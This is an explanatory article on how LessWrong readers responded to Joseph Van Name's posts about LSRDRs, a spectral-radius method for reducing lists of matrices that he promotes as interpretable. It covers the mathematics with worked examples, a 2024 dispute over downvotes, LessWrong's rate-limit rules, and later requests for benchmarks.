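# How LessWrong readers received Joseph Van Name's posts on LSRDRs

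## LSRDRs and what Van Name told LessWrong about them

Joseph Van Name, a mathematician and cryptocurrency developer, has posted on the website LessWrong since 2023 about a way to approximate a list of large matrices with a list of smaller ones. The method is called L2,d-spectral radius dimensionality reduction, or LSRDR, and Van Name uses the same abbreviation for the resulting small matrices. Van Name claims that people can understand LSRDRs in a way that nobody yet understands neural networks, and that AI built from such models would therefore be safer.

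LessWrong is a community blog "devoted to refining the art of rationality", according to the tagline above the feed of its posts in LessWrong.ru's *Новости LessWrong.com* (2026). Many of those posts concern the dangers of advanced AI. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model, matters to LessWrong's readers because a neural network is a mass of numbers, and even its developers cannot reliably tell from them what it will do or why.

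Van Name, already a regular user that year, posted a self-introduction in July 2023 in an open thread, a page where users say hello and raise small points. Van Name mentioned having a PhD in mathematics and being "a cryptocurrency creator", and named two aims, to interpret existing machine learning models with LSRDRs and to produce new models that are easier to interpret. Much of the rest of the post was a formula. One reader, who had been wondering whether code-breaking techniques could help to check machine learning products, replied that the idea looked promising at a glance and asked to see more. Van Name promised further posts and added that spectral methods, which include LSRDRs, would probably not replace deep neural networks. On 4 August, Van Name added a line complaining that people on the site "really seem to dislike mathematics" and that it might be better to go elsewhere.

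### The definition

Multiplying a vector by a square matrix A usually changes its direction. A only rescales certain non-zero vectors v, so that Av = λv, and the number λ is called an eigenvalue of A. The spectral radius, ρ(A), is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues, and it measures how fast the powers A, A², A³, ... grow.

The tensor product A⊗B is the matrix formed by replacing each entry a of A with the block aB. If A is n×n and B is d×d, then A⊗B is nd×nd. When B is a single number, A⊗B is A multiplied by that number.

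Now take r matrices A1, …, Ar of size n×n and choose a smaller size d. For any candidate list X1, …, Xr of d×d matrices, the fitness is

ρ(A1⊗X1 + … + Ar⊗Xr) / ρ(X1⊗X1 + … + Xr⊗Xr)^(1/2).

The top of the fraction grows when the small matrices line up with the large ones. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of size, so doubling every X doesn't change the fitness. An LSRDR is a list X1, …, Xr at which the fitness has a local maximum, meaning that no small change to the entries raises it. This is the version for real numbers, and the versions for complex numbers and quaternions, a four-dimensional number system, differ slightly. The usual way to find an LSRDR is gradient ascent, which starts from random entries and repeatedly makes the small change that raises the fitness fastest, until no such change helps.

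Dividing the fitness by ρ(A1⊗A1 + … + Ar⊗Ar)^(1/2), which does not depend on the Xs, gives a score between 0 and 1. Van Name treats this score as a version of cosine similarity for lists of matrices. Cosine similarity is the standard measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction.

Van Name devised LSRDRs for cryptography, not AI safety. They were meant to evaluate block ciphers, algorithms such as AES that scramble data in fixed-size blocks under a secret key. The immediate reason was a cryptocurrency called Circcash. In a comment under the post *Interpreting a dimensionality reduction of a collection of matrices* (2023), Van Name explained that Circcash mining, the computing work that earns new coins, was meant to speed the development of reversible computing hardware and so needed its own cryptographic algorithm. Circcash launched before Van Name had thoroughly checked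 that algorithm's security, and LSRDRs were one of the tools built afterwards to do so. The check was still incomplete in 2023 because it required reducing matrices with 2³²−1 rows, over four billion.

### Two cases by hand

With d = 1 every X is a single number and the arithmetic is short. Let A1 = diag(3, 1) and A2 = diag(4, 1), where diag(3, 1) is the 2×2 matrix with 3 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Write x and y for X1 and X2. The sum A1⊗X1 + A2⊗X2 is diag(3x + 4y, x + y), and the eigenvalues of a diagonal matrix are its diagonal entries, so the fitness is

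max(|3x + 4y|, |x + y|) / √(x² + y²).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |3x + 4y| is at most 5√(x² + y²), with equality only at multiples of (3, 4), where the fitness is 25/5 = 5. The term |x + y| alone would peak at (1, 1), but the other term already gives 7/√2 there, about 4.95, and the fitness still increases towards (3, 4). Runs that start at (1, 0) and (0, 1) begin with fitness 3 and 4 respectively, and both climb to 5. So there is one maximum, up to scaling. The reduction has kept the first diagonal entries of the two matrices, 3 and 4, and discarded the second ones.

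If the matrices are instead A1 = diag(1, 0) and A2 = diag(0, 1), the fitness becomes max(|x|, |y|) / √(x² + y²). It peaks at 1 at both (1, 0) and (0, 1), and falls to about 0.71 between them, at (1, 1). Neither peak is a multiple of the other, so these are two different LSRDRs of the same data, and which one gradient ascent finds depends on whether |x| or |y| was larger at the start. This is not a special case, since slightly altering the entries of A1 and A2 moves the peaks without removing either. With A1 = diag(2, 0), the peaks have different heights, 2 and 1, and about 30 per cent of random starting directions lead to the lower one.

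Van Name uses "pseudodeterminism" for training that always or nearly always ends in the same model, whatever the random starting point. Some of the posts use a strict version, in which the fitness function has exactly one local maximum. A weaker version requires only that all local maxima have the same height. The (3, 4) example meets the strict definition if multiples count as one model, the pair of equal peaks meets only the weaker one, and the pair of unequal peaks meets neither. Uniqueness is therefore at best typical of LSRDRs, and Van Name generally uses the word "typically".

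For larger d, "the same model" also covers any list made by replacing every Xj with CXjC⁻¹, where C is an invertible matrix, because this leaves the fitness unchanged. *Interpreting a dimensionality reduction* counts such lists as one, along with lists that differ by a constant factor. It also reports that an LSRDR can typically be written as Xj = RAjS, with the same two rectangular matrices R and S for every j. In the (3, 4) example, R and S pick out the top left entry.

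### From uniqueness to safety

Van Name has argued to LessWrong, in various forms, that repeated training gives the same model, so the model holds no randomness left over from its starting point. He says this makes the model easier to interpret, and that a model people can interpret is safer. These steps have very different kinds of support.

The evidence that repeated training gives the same model comes from computer experiments that rerun gradient ascent from new random starts and compare the results. *Interpreting a dimensionality reduction* relies on runs made between 14 and 19 August 2023. Van Name warned there that the effects do not appear on all inputs and said that a fuller theory with proofs would be welcome. The closest result to a proof on LessWrong is for a related method, the MPO word embedding, which represents each word by a matrix instead of a vector. In *Interpreting a matrix-valued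 word embedding with a mathematically proven characterization of all optima* (2023), Van Name identified every optimal embedding of a text in which no word occurs twice, but conceded that a proof for realistic text is probably out of reach. Even in the simple case, many different embeddings can share the maximum score, which the theorem gives as √(d/n) for n words and d×d matrices.

If every starting point leads to the same model, then the model retains no randomness from the starting point. This requires the model itself to repeat, and a repeating score is not enough. *Interpreting a matrix-valued word embedding* treats the two as equivalent. Van Name observed there that the fitness level reached in training often has zero or very low entropy (it hardly varies between runs) and concluded that the trained embeddings hold little or no random information. But in the example with two equal peaks,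 the score is 1 every time, and the finished model still shows which of two random numbers was larger.

One of Van Name's own showcase examples, the octonions, also has a repeatable score without a repeatable model. The octonions are an eight-dimensional number system in which the length of a product is the product of the lengths. When multiplication by each of the eight basis elements is written as a matrix, the best fitness for real LSRDRs in Van Name's experiments is √d. The d = 1 case is easy to check by hand. Any combination of the eight matrices stretches all vectors by the same factor, so every choice of the eight numbers that make up the model scores exactly 1, and training leaves the model wherever it started.

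Van Name has proved that, in a related family of models built from quantum operators, certain symmetries of the training data carry over to the best model if that model is unique. Applying such a symmetry to the best model gives a model that scores just as well, so if there is only one best model, the two must be identical. The theorem assumes uniqueness, and for these models too, the evidence for uniqueness comes from experiments.

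Whether a model without leftover randomness is easier to interpret is a matter of opinion, though some worked cases support the idea. The best one concerns graphs, which are networks of nodes joined by edges. Van Name's August 2023 post gives each pair of nodes its own matrix, with the weight of their connection as its only non-zero entry, and reduces the whole collection to size d. In many runs the result picked out d nodes, typically the d nodes whose table of squared connection weights among themselves has the largest spectral radius. Suppose nodes 1, 2 and 3 are all joined to each other and node 4 is joined only to node 3. The spectral radius is 2 for the triangle {1, 2, 3}, about 1.41 for {1, 3, 4} or {2, 3, 4}, and 1 for {1, 2, 4}. By Van Name's rule, a reduction to d = 3 should pick the triangle. A person can then describe the trained model in one sentence as the most tightly connected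 group of its size, and it is fair to call that a complete interpretation.

That interpretation also comes from a model trained on very tidy data, as does the one for the octonions. Many standard statistical methods provably have a single best solution, but that doesn't make a solution with a hundred thousand coefficients any easier to read. Uniqueness does remove one obstacle, since nobody has to explain features of the model that came from the random start. How much of the difficulty of understanding neural networks comes from such features is an open question, and Van Name's evidence on it is limited. In one experiment, Van Name trained two networks on the same randomly chosen pairs of 32-bit strings and compared the networks using a similarity score based on the spectral radius. They were less alike than random vectors would be, and he concluded that trained networks are too messy to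 understand well. However, the networks had only noise to learn from, so the result is weak evidence about networks trained on language or images.

The last step, from interpretable to safer, is also opinion, and Van Name offered it as a hope in July 2023. In the same comment, he gave a second reason not to worry, which was that LSRDRs "do not seem directly dangerous at the moment" because they cannot replace neural networks. The two reasons conflict, because LSRDRs would make AI much safer only if they took over a good part of what neural networks do, and by then their weakness would no longer be reassuring. Van Name accepts some loss of performance in exchange for interpretability, and from 2025 on readers mainly asked how large that loss is.

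### The main posts

The exchanges with readers took place under these pages:

- **July 2023:** the self-introduction in the open thread, with the complaint added on 4 August.
- **August 2023:** *Interpreting a dimensionality reduction*, on LSRDRs of graphs, edited on 10 January 2024.
- **By 8 September 2023:** *Interpreting a matrix-valued word embedding*, on the MPO word embedding. The date is that of an addition to the post.
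- **By January 2024:** *When performing a dimensionality reduction on tensors, the trace is often zero*, on a related method for tensors, which are tables of numbers with more than two dimensions.
- **By 28 May 2025:** a post on computing LSRDRs without gradient ascent, which Van Name extended until 7 June.
- **Shortform:** a running page of brief notes, among them the octonion calculations, which Van Name corrected on 22 September 2024.

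## Readers' questions about the mathematics in 2023

Few people commented on Van Name's mathematics in 2023. Those who did were polite and mostly wanted a clearer presentation or an explanation of the work's purpose. Hardly anyone questioned whether the mathematics was right.

### Graphs and tensors

The August post on graphs, *Interpreting a dimensionality reduction of a collection of matrices*, made the claim that was easiest to check, that an LSRDR typically picks out the group of d nodes whose connections to one another have the largest spectral radius. Van Name also explained that this group is of interest because the number of m-step routes that stay inside a group grows roughly like the mth power of its spectral radius. A triangle, where each node has two neighbors, has 3 × 2ᵐ such routes. In a simple unweighted graph, the best possible group is a clique, in which every pair of nodes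 shares an edge.

Finding a clique of a given size is an NP-complete problem, so Van Name did not expect any method to solve every case quickly. He offered LSRDRs as a heuristic that would probably fail on exceptionally difficult graphs. No reader asked whether LSRDRs find more cliques than other heuristics for the problem, or find them faster.

The one reader who commented asked about Van Name's situation rather than the mathematics. Van Name had an original research programme and, as far as the reader knew, no paid research position. The reader asked whether there was a summary of the programme's aims and methods, and what sort of feedback Van Name wanted from collaborators, employers or investors. Van Name replied that he was looking for investors in Circcash and was willing to consult on the use of LSRDRs in machine learning. In response to the request for a summary, he described how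 LSRDRs had come out of the work on Circcash and mentioned other uses, such as embeddings of words and graphs. He also linked to two notes in Circcash's online code repository, one on cryptographic tests that remained to be done and one on using Circcash to advance AI safety. A newcomer would still have had to piece the programme together from the reply and the notes.

In the same reply, Van Name wrote that Circcash mining, by encouraging reversible computing, "will accelerate the development of more advanced AI". Reversible computers can run their steps backwards and could in principle use far less energy than ordinary ones. Van Name concluded that he should use what he had learned to help get reversible computing used for good. LessWrong's readers might have been expected to dispute the claim about AI, especially as a pitch to investors, but the exchange ended there.

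The other August post, *When performing a dimensionality reduction on tensors*, is harder to follow. Van Name treats a tensor as a polynomial in variables whose order matters, so that xy and yx are different terms. The method replaces each variable with a d×d matrix and looks for the matrices that give the polynomial the largest spectral radius relative to their own size. This can save a lot of space, since a cubic polynomial in 100 variables can have a million coefficients, while a hundred 5×5 matrices have 2,500 entries.

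The main finding concerns the trace, which is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For random complex polynomials of degree n, Van Name often found that the trace of a product of m trained matrices was zero unless m was a multiple of n. The post gives no worked example, but the polynomial xyz with d = 3 provides one. An optimal choice of matrices passes three coordinates round a ring:

- X moves the second coordinate to first place.
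- Y moves the third coordinate to second place.
- Z moves the first coordinate to third place.

The diagonal of a product shows how much of each coordinate returns to its original position. After one or two moves, nothing has returned, so the trace is zero. The three moves in XYZ return the first coordinate to its position, and the trace is 1. A random polynomial has no such built-in cycle, but zeros appeared there too. Van Name had no developed explanation for them, although he thought one was "probably within reach".

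That was a specific open question, and a reader with the right background could have worked on it. The post's only comment is a complaint about people "downvoting mathematics without commenting at all". No one pointed out a slip in the evidence that training is repeatable, either. Van Name wrote that two runs "with the same initialization" typically reach the same fitness, but two runs of plain gradient ascent from the same starting point would agree anyway. He presumably meant different starting points, since otherwise the observation would not be evidence about leftover randomness.

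### The word embedding

Van Name argued that the d×d matrices in his matrix product optimized (MPO) word embedding can keep the meanings of a word like "bank" separate, whereas a vector merges them. Training multiplies the matrices of all the words in a text, in order, and adjusts them to maximize the spectral radius of the product. The score for a text of n words is the nth root of that spectral radius. To stop the matrices from growing, Van Name requires the sum of f(a)f(a)\* over every word a in the vocabulary to equal the identity matrix, where f(a) is the word's matrix and f(a)\* is its conjugate transpose. This condition also spreads the matrices over all d dimensions. Each matrix has to fit with those of the neighbouring words because the order of multiplication matters.

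The post's theorem that the maximum score is √(d/n) when no word occurs twice and d is no larger than n has a fairly short proof. Define the size of a matrix as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The spectral radius of a product is at most the product of the sizes, and the condition on the matrices fixes the sum of the squared sizes at d. Numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are all equal, so the product of the sizes is largest when each word's matrix has a squared size of d/n.

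To reach that limit, every matrix must have rank one, which means that it acts on a single input direction and sends it to a single output direction. Each matrix's output direction must also be the next matrix's input direction. Finally, the n directions must be evenly spread, so that no direction in the space gets more weight than another. Mathematicians call such a set an equal norm tight frame.

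One reader replied that the work might be interesting and could conceivably be "pretty cool", but that they couldn't evaluate it in the time they were willing to spend on the post. Too many of the expressions were unfamiliar, and the reader saw no way to reach the conclusions about interpretability without working through them. They suggested showing the embedding of a five-word dataset on a chart, then explaining how to read the chart and why the formulas lead to it. They thought this would introduce the mathematics to people who didn't know it or were rusty, and save everyone else some effort. The reader added that Van Name might be writing only for people who already had the background. In that case, they said, he should post more of the same, and somebody suitable would probably come across it eventually.

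Van Name thanked the reader and said he planned more posts of similar technical depth, though this one had more mathematics than usual because it included a proof. He said others had also told him to be aware of prerequisites, and that he would keep them in mind.

Van Name did not supply the five-word chart. In a longer follow-up, he described the tight frames as particles on a sphere that push one another towards right angles. He liked the idea of animations and had posted many on YouTube and TikTok, but he thought viewers also needed the technical details and feared most would skip them. He therefore usually tried to make the animations "more satisfying than informative".

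When d = 2, the chart can be drawn as five arrows from the centre of a regular pentagon to its corners, one for each word in order. Each word's matrix turns the next word's arrow to lie along the word's own arrow and shrinks it to √(2/5) of its length, or about 63 per cent. The matrix sends anything at right angles to the next word's arrow to zero. The word after the fifth is the first, so multiplying all five matrices carries the first arrow through the whole text and back to its original direction, shrunk at each of the five steps. The spectral radius of the product is about 0.10, and its fifth root is 0.63, the highest score the theorem allows.

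The chart would also have shown the reader that the pentagon is only one of infinitely many optimal arrangements. Two arrows at right angles, together with three more at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, are also optimal, and the pair can sit at any angle to the other three. Van Name acknowledged in the follow-up that tight frames are not unique and said that this makes them "impossible to interpret", but that MPO word embeddings have "much more uniqueness properties". However, in the case the theorem covers, the optimal embeddings are built directly from tight frames, so they are not unique either. This is the only case with a complete proof, and it gives little support to the idea that training leaves nothing random behind.

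The theorem is not much help with word meanings either. The reader thought an embedding would be useful if it reliably separated the senses of a word. But in a text without repeated words, no word appears in two contexts and the optimal matrices have rank one, so there are no separate senses to find. Van Name's argument about words with several meanings needed a test on ordinary text.

Some of the density the reader complained of was avoidable. The post introduces matrices of quaternions at length before defining the embedding, although Van Name told readers interested only in real and complex numbers that they could skip this part. Training with real matrices can get stuck unless it starts from suitable values, such as random positive entries, while training with complex or quaternionic matrices is less sensitive to the starting values. Van Name wrote in the follow-up that the solution for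 real matrices was obvious in hindsight, but that at the time he had thought he had to use complex or quaternionic ones. He still expected quaternions to perform better, and added on 8 September that experiments were needed to find out by how much.

That introduction also contains an error that nobody raised in the comments. Van Name describes O(3), the group of rotations and reflections of three-dimensional space, as connected, but it is not, because no continuous change turns a rotation into a reflection. SO(3), which contains only the rotations, is connected. The theorem does not depend on the error, but a reader who knew the subject and checked the post closely would probably have noticed it. The only other query was whether the formulas were displaying properly, and Van Name fixed them by adding a space.

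### Comments elsewhere on the site

Van Name also wrote about LSRDRs in comments on other people's posts. *Six and a half intuitions for SVD* is another user's introduction to the singular value decomposition, a standard way to break a matrix into rotations and scalings. Van Name called the decomposition great but listed six deficiencies, then defined LSRDRs and explained how to apply them to three kinds of tensor. He ended by saying he would have explained why LSRDRs often behave well if the comment "were not long enough already". His comment is the only one on the post, and nobody replied to it.

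Van Name described a set of data points with 2n coordinates, half of which vary mostly along the first n coordinates and half mostly along the last n. The variances are 1 in the main directions and 0.1 in the others. Principal component analysis, a close relative of the singular value decomposition, looks for the directions in which the data as a whole vary most. Here the average variance is 0.55 in every direction, so only chance differences in the sample determine which directions the method picks. Van Name reported that an LSRDR of such data was close to the first n coordinates, and so identified one of the two groups.

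This is a fair point against principal component analysis, though a method designed to find clusters would have been a stronger comparison. The result is also evidence against uniqueness, because the two groups are mirror images of each other and the last n coordinates should be an equally good answer.

One of the six deficiencies is awkward for Van Name's own case. Every matrix has a singular value decomposition, which is unique except when scalings repeat. Van Name counted this as a weakness, because users of a method that always returns an answer can't tell from the result that they have chosen the wrong tool. LSRDRs can show this, and he advised trying something else if repeated runs give many different results. This is sensible advice, but it means uniqueness has to be tested on each new set of data, which is not enough to support the argument for safer AI.

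A reader who tried to follow the definition in the comment would have had trouble early on, because the fitness formula uses a symbol, Φ, that Van Name didn't define there. In December 2023, a user called Algon pointed out a similar small notation problem on Van Name's shortform, where one symbol stood for two different quantities. Van Name corrected it the next day. Algon had evidently read the formula closely, and none of the other commenters that year had found a problem with it.

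## The January 2024 argument over downvotes, and the site's rate limits

Van Name's sharpest exchange with a LessWrong reader was about karma, the score based on other users' votes. It took place in January 2024 under another user's post, *Apologizing is a Core Rationalist Skill*. During the argument, Van Name said he had edited two of his own posts, both marked as edited on 10 January 2024.

The post on apologizing had described karma as a convenient numerical stand-in for social status on the site. Van Name quoted the line and replied that as long as he got "massive downvotes for talking correctly about mathematics", everyone should regard karma as a joke. He then applied the post's advice to its readers, arguing that a community does better to admit a weakness than to double down, and that LessWrong's weakness was its dislike of mathematics. He added that if its members couldn't admit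 such things, they might fall again for something like FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose collapse in 2022 exposed a large fraud.

In a comment from about the same time, Van Name wrote that if anyone wanted him to apply his techniques to GPT, OpenAI's language model, he would prefer each word to be represented as a 64×64 matrix instead of a vector of 4,096 numbers. Both hold the same amount of data, but his methods need matrices that he can multiply together. Cutting an existing vector into 64 rows would not be enough, because nothing in the model's training gives those rows a meaning.

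### A reader's advice

Van Name's main critic in the thread, a reader who worked in software, had brought up the notation in Van Name's posts. Van Name answered that questions about notation belonged under the mathematical posts. He wrote that raising them in this thread was condescending and showed that the reader had not even tried to read his work. The reader conceded that this was partly fair, then read two of the posts.

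The reader evidently chose *When performing a dimensionality reduction on tensors, the trace is often zero* first. The reader thought it read like the middle section of a post that would already have been dense. It lacked an opening that explained the problem and the benefit of the method. The title sounded approachable, so it attracted laypeople who then found a lot of difficult mathematics. The reader doubted they could ask a meaningful question without spending hours on the details.

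The reader liked the August post on graphs much better because it had an introduction, a summary, and enough ordinary text for someone who understood only part of the mathematics to follow. The few people who saw it seemed to like it. The reader guessed that its title, which ends "as two positive semidefinite block diagonal matrices", had put off everyone except full-time researchers. The other post's title was too inviting, so people couldn't tell from either title whether the post was for them.

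The reader also said that good mathematical writing lets people skip a hard proof at first, trust the result and still learn something, and suggested including any small examples that Van Name had played with while working out a post. The reader added that people outside the field tend not to comment on postgraduate mathematics unless the writer specifically invites them to, which would make the silence under Van Name's posts mostly politeness.

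Van Name reported that he had made a few minor, mostly cosmetic edits to both posts. He also used his usual argument to answer the two questions the reader had found missing. He said the problem was that neural networks are "horribly uninterpretable" and seem full of random information, and the gain was more mathematical systems that were bound to be interpretable. He defended the posts by saying that they were short, contained little beyond a definition of the fitness function and his experimental observations, and therefore had no proofs to work through.

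The posts were short because Van Name had left out the explanation the reader wanted, so this defence nearly restates the complaint. His two answers were clear and would have made a good first paragraph. But the edited tensor post still begins with the definition of the method, and the case for interpretability comes in the conclusion, after all the formulas, where a reader who gave up early would miss it.

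They also misunderstood each other about the purpose of examples. Van Name explained that he experimented on random complex matrices small enough for the code to run quickly but large enough to show what was going on. He did not want to make observations about tiny matrices that had no relevance to the real world. That is a sensible standard for evidence, but the reader had asked for examples to help them understand. A 2×2 matrix can show a newcomer what a spectral radius is, even if it doesn't support any claim about larger matrices.

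### From mathematics to manners

The reader agreed with Van Name that mathematics was important and that people on the site might need persuading to "take their medicine". Several respected members had made the same point before. The reader thought the best way to persuade them was to put those two answers at the start of each post, and perhaps to label the titles as math heavy. The reader also warned that anything that reads as whining lowers a writer's status, even when the writer is right, and that complaints about internet points nearly always read that way.

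The warning was probably accurate, but it ended any chance of agreement. Van Name replied that talk of whining and lost status was a good way to make him dislike the community and consider its members anti-intellectuals. He asked whether people there should try to interpret large sections of language models "while simultaneously being afraid of quaternions". He also found it ironic that people had accused him of going off topic for pointing out a fault under a post about owning up to faults. The reader answered that a conversation about karma has to include what affects votes, and that Van Name was arguing against a position nobody had taken.

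Van Name's next comment was the most mathematical in the thread. He set out to show that the notions in his posts are basic ones that arise naturally in machine learning:

- **Tensor product.** Some data come in a grid, and Van Name argued that a network's weights should reflect this structure, as they do in the convolutional networks used for images. The savings can be large. A general matrix acting on a 32×32 grid has over a million entries, while a tensor product of two 32×32 matrices takes only 2,048 numbers to specify.
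- **Trace.** The trace of A measures how far A maps vectors onto themselves. If v is a random vector whose coordinates are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, the average value of ⟨Av, v⟩ is exactly the trace. For diag(3, 1), this quantity is 3v₁² + v₂², and its average is 3 + 1 = 4.
- **Spectral radius.** Suppose that a smooth function leaves some point fixed, and that someone applies the function over and over, starting nearby. The results approach the fixed point if the matrix of the function's derivatives there has a spectral radius below 1. If the spectral radius is above 1, they generally do not.

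This is all standard material, and Van Name describes it correctly, apart from special starting points in the last case. He added that the trace, the determinant and the spectral radius are basic operations on the eigenvalues. The list doesn't answer the reader's objection, though, because a post can be hard to follow even if every notion in it is basic, particularly if the author never explains the reason for combining them. The reader pointed out that they had never disagreed with any of this, and that gaps in their own mathematics were "a me problem not a you problem". In the comment with the list, Van Name had also written that many people on the site "just act like clowns", and that karma would be a good metric only if people there valued substance over fluff.

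### Counting the votes

The reader's main argument was that Van Name needed at least three or four unstated steps to get from a post with two or three downvotes to the conclusion that everyone on LessWrong hates mathematics. His lowest-scoring post had a score of zero, with three votes besides his own. If every vote counted for one point, including Van Name's own upvote, those three votes would be two downvotes and one upvote. Strong votes count for more, so other combinations are possible, but three people are a small sample of LessWrong's readers. The reader remarked that Van Name knew enough mathematics to understand the hazard of generalizing from so small a sample.

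On this evidence, the claim of massive downvoting was wrong about the posts' scores in January 2024, though some may have been lower when Van Name first complained. The reader also counted only posts, and Van Name had written a good deal of mathematics in comments and on his shortform page. A later comment, dated 28 May and probably Van Name's own, has a score of 8. It appears under his 2025 post on computing LSRDRs without gradient ascent and links back to the tensor post. One comment is also a small sample, but its score does not fit with general hostility to the subject.

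Van Name replied that he would work with whatever data he had. He argued that if karma rested on so little information, that was a fault of karma and further evidence that people on the site did not want to deal with mathematics. He was right that three votes are a poor measure of quality, but they are an equally poor measure of hostility, which weakens his inference as much as it weakens the score. The votes suggest instead that few people read the post, or that few of those who did felt able to judge it.

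With his phrase about "talking correctly", Van Name also treats karma as a measure of correctness. LessWrong users generally vote on posts according to whether they want to see more or fewer like them, and comments have a separate vote for agreement. Someone can downvote a post containing a correct theorem because they find the post unreadable or uninteresting, without meaning that the mathematics is wrong. Van Name may reasonably think this is a bad way to treat mathematics.

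Van Name's complaints drew heavy downvoting. When the reader asked for more of his reasoning, he said that he had shared enough and had vowed not to discuss such things anymore "except possibly with lots of obfuscation". He said the discussion was only convincing him that these were not people he wanted around him, and that it was up to the community to act better, after which he would naturally think better of it. In the last comment of the exchange, the reader replied that people on a discussion forum are presumed to be open to discussion, accused him of trolling, and announced a strong downvote on much of the thread for the time it had wasted.

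The one voter in the thread who explained a set of strong downvotes was objecting to Van Name's conduct in an argument. That voter had also read two of his posts and liked something in one of them. Van Name took very similar advice well under his word embedding post, where he thanked the reader who gave it. But in his complaint under the tensor post, he called people on the site "very low quality specimens", and anyone who finished the mathematics and had a question would have seen that first.

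Van Name did not think the problem was limited to LessWrong. Commenting on another user's proposal that involved a market for mathematical theorems, he doubted that the market would find many customers because he thought society as a whole did not appreciate mathematics enough.

### How the rate limits work

In 2023 LessWrong began automatically limiting how often heavily downvoted users can post and comment. The moderator Raemon (2023) explained the system in *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* and later updated the list of rules, which is dated 25 January 2025. The thresholds below may therefore differ from those in force during Van Name's argument a year earlier.

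The system uses a user's total karma along with their "recent karma", which is the net score that other people's votes have given to the user's last 20 posts and comments. It also counts how many different people have downvoted that recent work, so that one angry reader can't have too large an effect. Newcomers with less than 5 total karma may write three comments a day and two posts a week. Users whose total is −1 or lower may write one comment a day and one post a fortnight. For everyone else, the limits on comments depend mainly on recent karma:

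| Recent karma | Minimum number of downvoters | Total karma | Comments allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | none | under 2,000 | 3 a day |
| −1 or less | 3 | any | 1 an hour |
| −5 or less | 4 | any | 1 a day |
| −15 or less | 4 | 500 or less | 1 every 3 days |
| −30 or less, counting only the past month's work | 5 | −1 or less | 1 a week |

LessWrong limits users to one post a week when their recent karma falls to −15 with four downvoters. The limit tightens in steps to one post every four weeks at −60, with at least five downvoters and negative total karma. A single post that falls to −15 with four downvoters also limits its author to one post a week.

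An imaginary user has a total karma of 100 and writes about a specialized subject. Fourteen of the user's last 20 comments are technical, and each has a score of 1 from other people's votes. The latest six come from an argument about the site, and four readers gave each of them an ordinary downvote worth one point. The user's recent karma is 14 − 24 = −10. With four downvoters, the user may write one comment a day. If a single reader had instead given each of the six a strong downvote worth four points, the recent karma would be the same, but the user could still write three comments a day.

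Suppose the user then goes back to the specialized subject and writes five more comments, which nobody votes on. The new comments push five of the older technical ones out of the last 20, and the user's recent karma drops to −15. The limit tightens to one comment every three days, although nobody has cast another downvote. In the replies to Raemon's post, one user who had been rate limited similarly warned that comments without votes can push well-liked ones too far back to offset a few strong downvotes. This is a drawback for anyone whose work few readers can judge. Waiting doesn't help, because the window covers the last 20 items regardless of age, except in the rule that uses the past month.

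Recent karma also combines votes on all subjects, so under rules like these, downvotes on a user's complaints can limit how often that user may publish mathematics. Van Name wrote at least eight comments in the January argument, enough to fill two fifths of the window.

The moderators themselves found flaws in the system. It counted different downvoters so that one opponent couldn't get somebody limited, but people who write a lot collect a few downvotes even on comments that most voters like. In the example, three stray downvoters plus the one determined opponent would make four, enough for the limit of one comment a day. The team later changed the system to count only people who had downvoted comments with a negative overall score, which removes the stray votes.

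Other changes are less clear. According to a note added to the rules, the escalating limits now apply only to users with negative karma, so the imaginary user with a total of 100 would be exempt. But the list under the note still gives that condition only for the harshest limits, and Raemon admitted that the explanation was poor. In another discussion, a moderator announced that the limits would no longer affect comments under a user's own posts, apart from a general rule of one comment every eight seconds. However, the list dated January 2025 still includes some limits that apply there. Such an exemption lets a limited user answer questions about their own post, but it does not cover comments on other people's posts, where Van Name made many of his comments.

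One user complained that people had voted down a factually correct claim because they did not know the subject. A moderator called this "a legitimately tricky problem" that karma would have even without rate limits. The moderator wrote that some cranks make technical-looking points but are confused, and that having many of them around drives away people who do real work. Voters often cannot tell the two apart, and the moderator knew of no simple fix. In this instance, the moderator thought the system probably should not have limited the user. The exchange was not about Van Name, but it supports his side better than the argument he made in January, because it assumes only that most voters can't check the mathematics, not that anyone hates it.

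There is no known public record of LessWrong rate limiting Van Name. His complaints in the thread were about votes, and he mentioned no restriction on posting or commenting. One moderator believed that the automatic limits affected very few people and suggested publishing a history of them so that users could confirm this. Without such a history, a short limit in the past could easily have left no public record.

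## Requests since 2025 for benchmarks and proof of usefulness

By late May 2025, Van Name had posted a way to compute LSRDRs without gradient ascent. It uses the formula Xj = RAjS, which typically describes an LSRDR up to a constant factor. The product P = SR is then a projection matrix, whose eigenvalues are all 0 or 1, and finding P is enough to work out the LSRDR.

The algorithm starts from a random projection P and repeats two steps. The first adjusts P slightly using the matrices A1, …, Ar, which leaves it not quite a projection. The second brings P back toward a projection by applying f(x) = 3x² − 2x³, which moves eigenvalues near 0 closer to 0 and those near 1 closer to 1. An eigenvalue of 0.9 becomes 0.972 after one application and 0.998 after two, while 0.2 falls to 0.104 and then to 0.03. Van Name reported, without proof, that the process typically converges at an exponential rate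 to a P that does not depend on the starting point.

Many different projections can fit the same LSRDR. For example, if n = 100, d = 5 and r = 10, many projections fit because R and S have 1,000 entries in total and the small matrices have only 250. The algorithm still typically returns the same projection every time, and Van Name counted this as extra information.

### A request for a comparison

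A reader asked whether Van Name was proposing LSRDRs as a general alternative to neural networks, and what they would offer for interpretability. The reader also wanted to see them compared with the word embedding in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on both performance and interpretability. "Even MNIST would be useful", they added. MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits, is an easy benchmark, but most people in machine learning know what a good score is and could have used a result to judge roughly how well LSRDRs performed.

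The reader found the post very hard to follow and had to guess what "LSRDR" stood for. The post's current version gives the full name only in the formal definition, after several formulas. The reader recommended LessWrong's feature for requesting feedback.

Van Name argued first that the new algorithm, an alternative to gradient ascent, was a sign that LSRDRs "behave mathematically" and are quite interpretable, because gradient ascent is a general tool for problems that nobody can solve any other way. He then repeated his case for pseudodeterminism, citing the absence of leftover randomness and the symmetry that a model inherits from its data. Real symmetric matrices, for example, lead to a symmetric P. He added that it is easier to prove theorems about problems with a unique solution, and pointed to earlier posts in which he had interpreted particular LSRDRs.

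A second algorithm is a useful check on the first. If both return the same matrices, the answer probably isn't an accident of either method, but someone still has to work out what the matrices mean.

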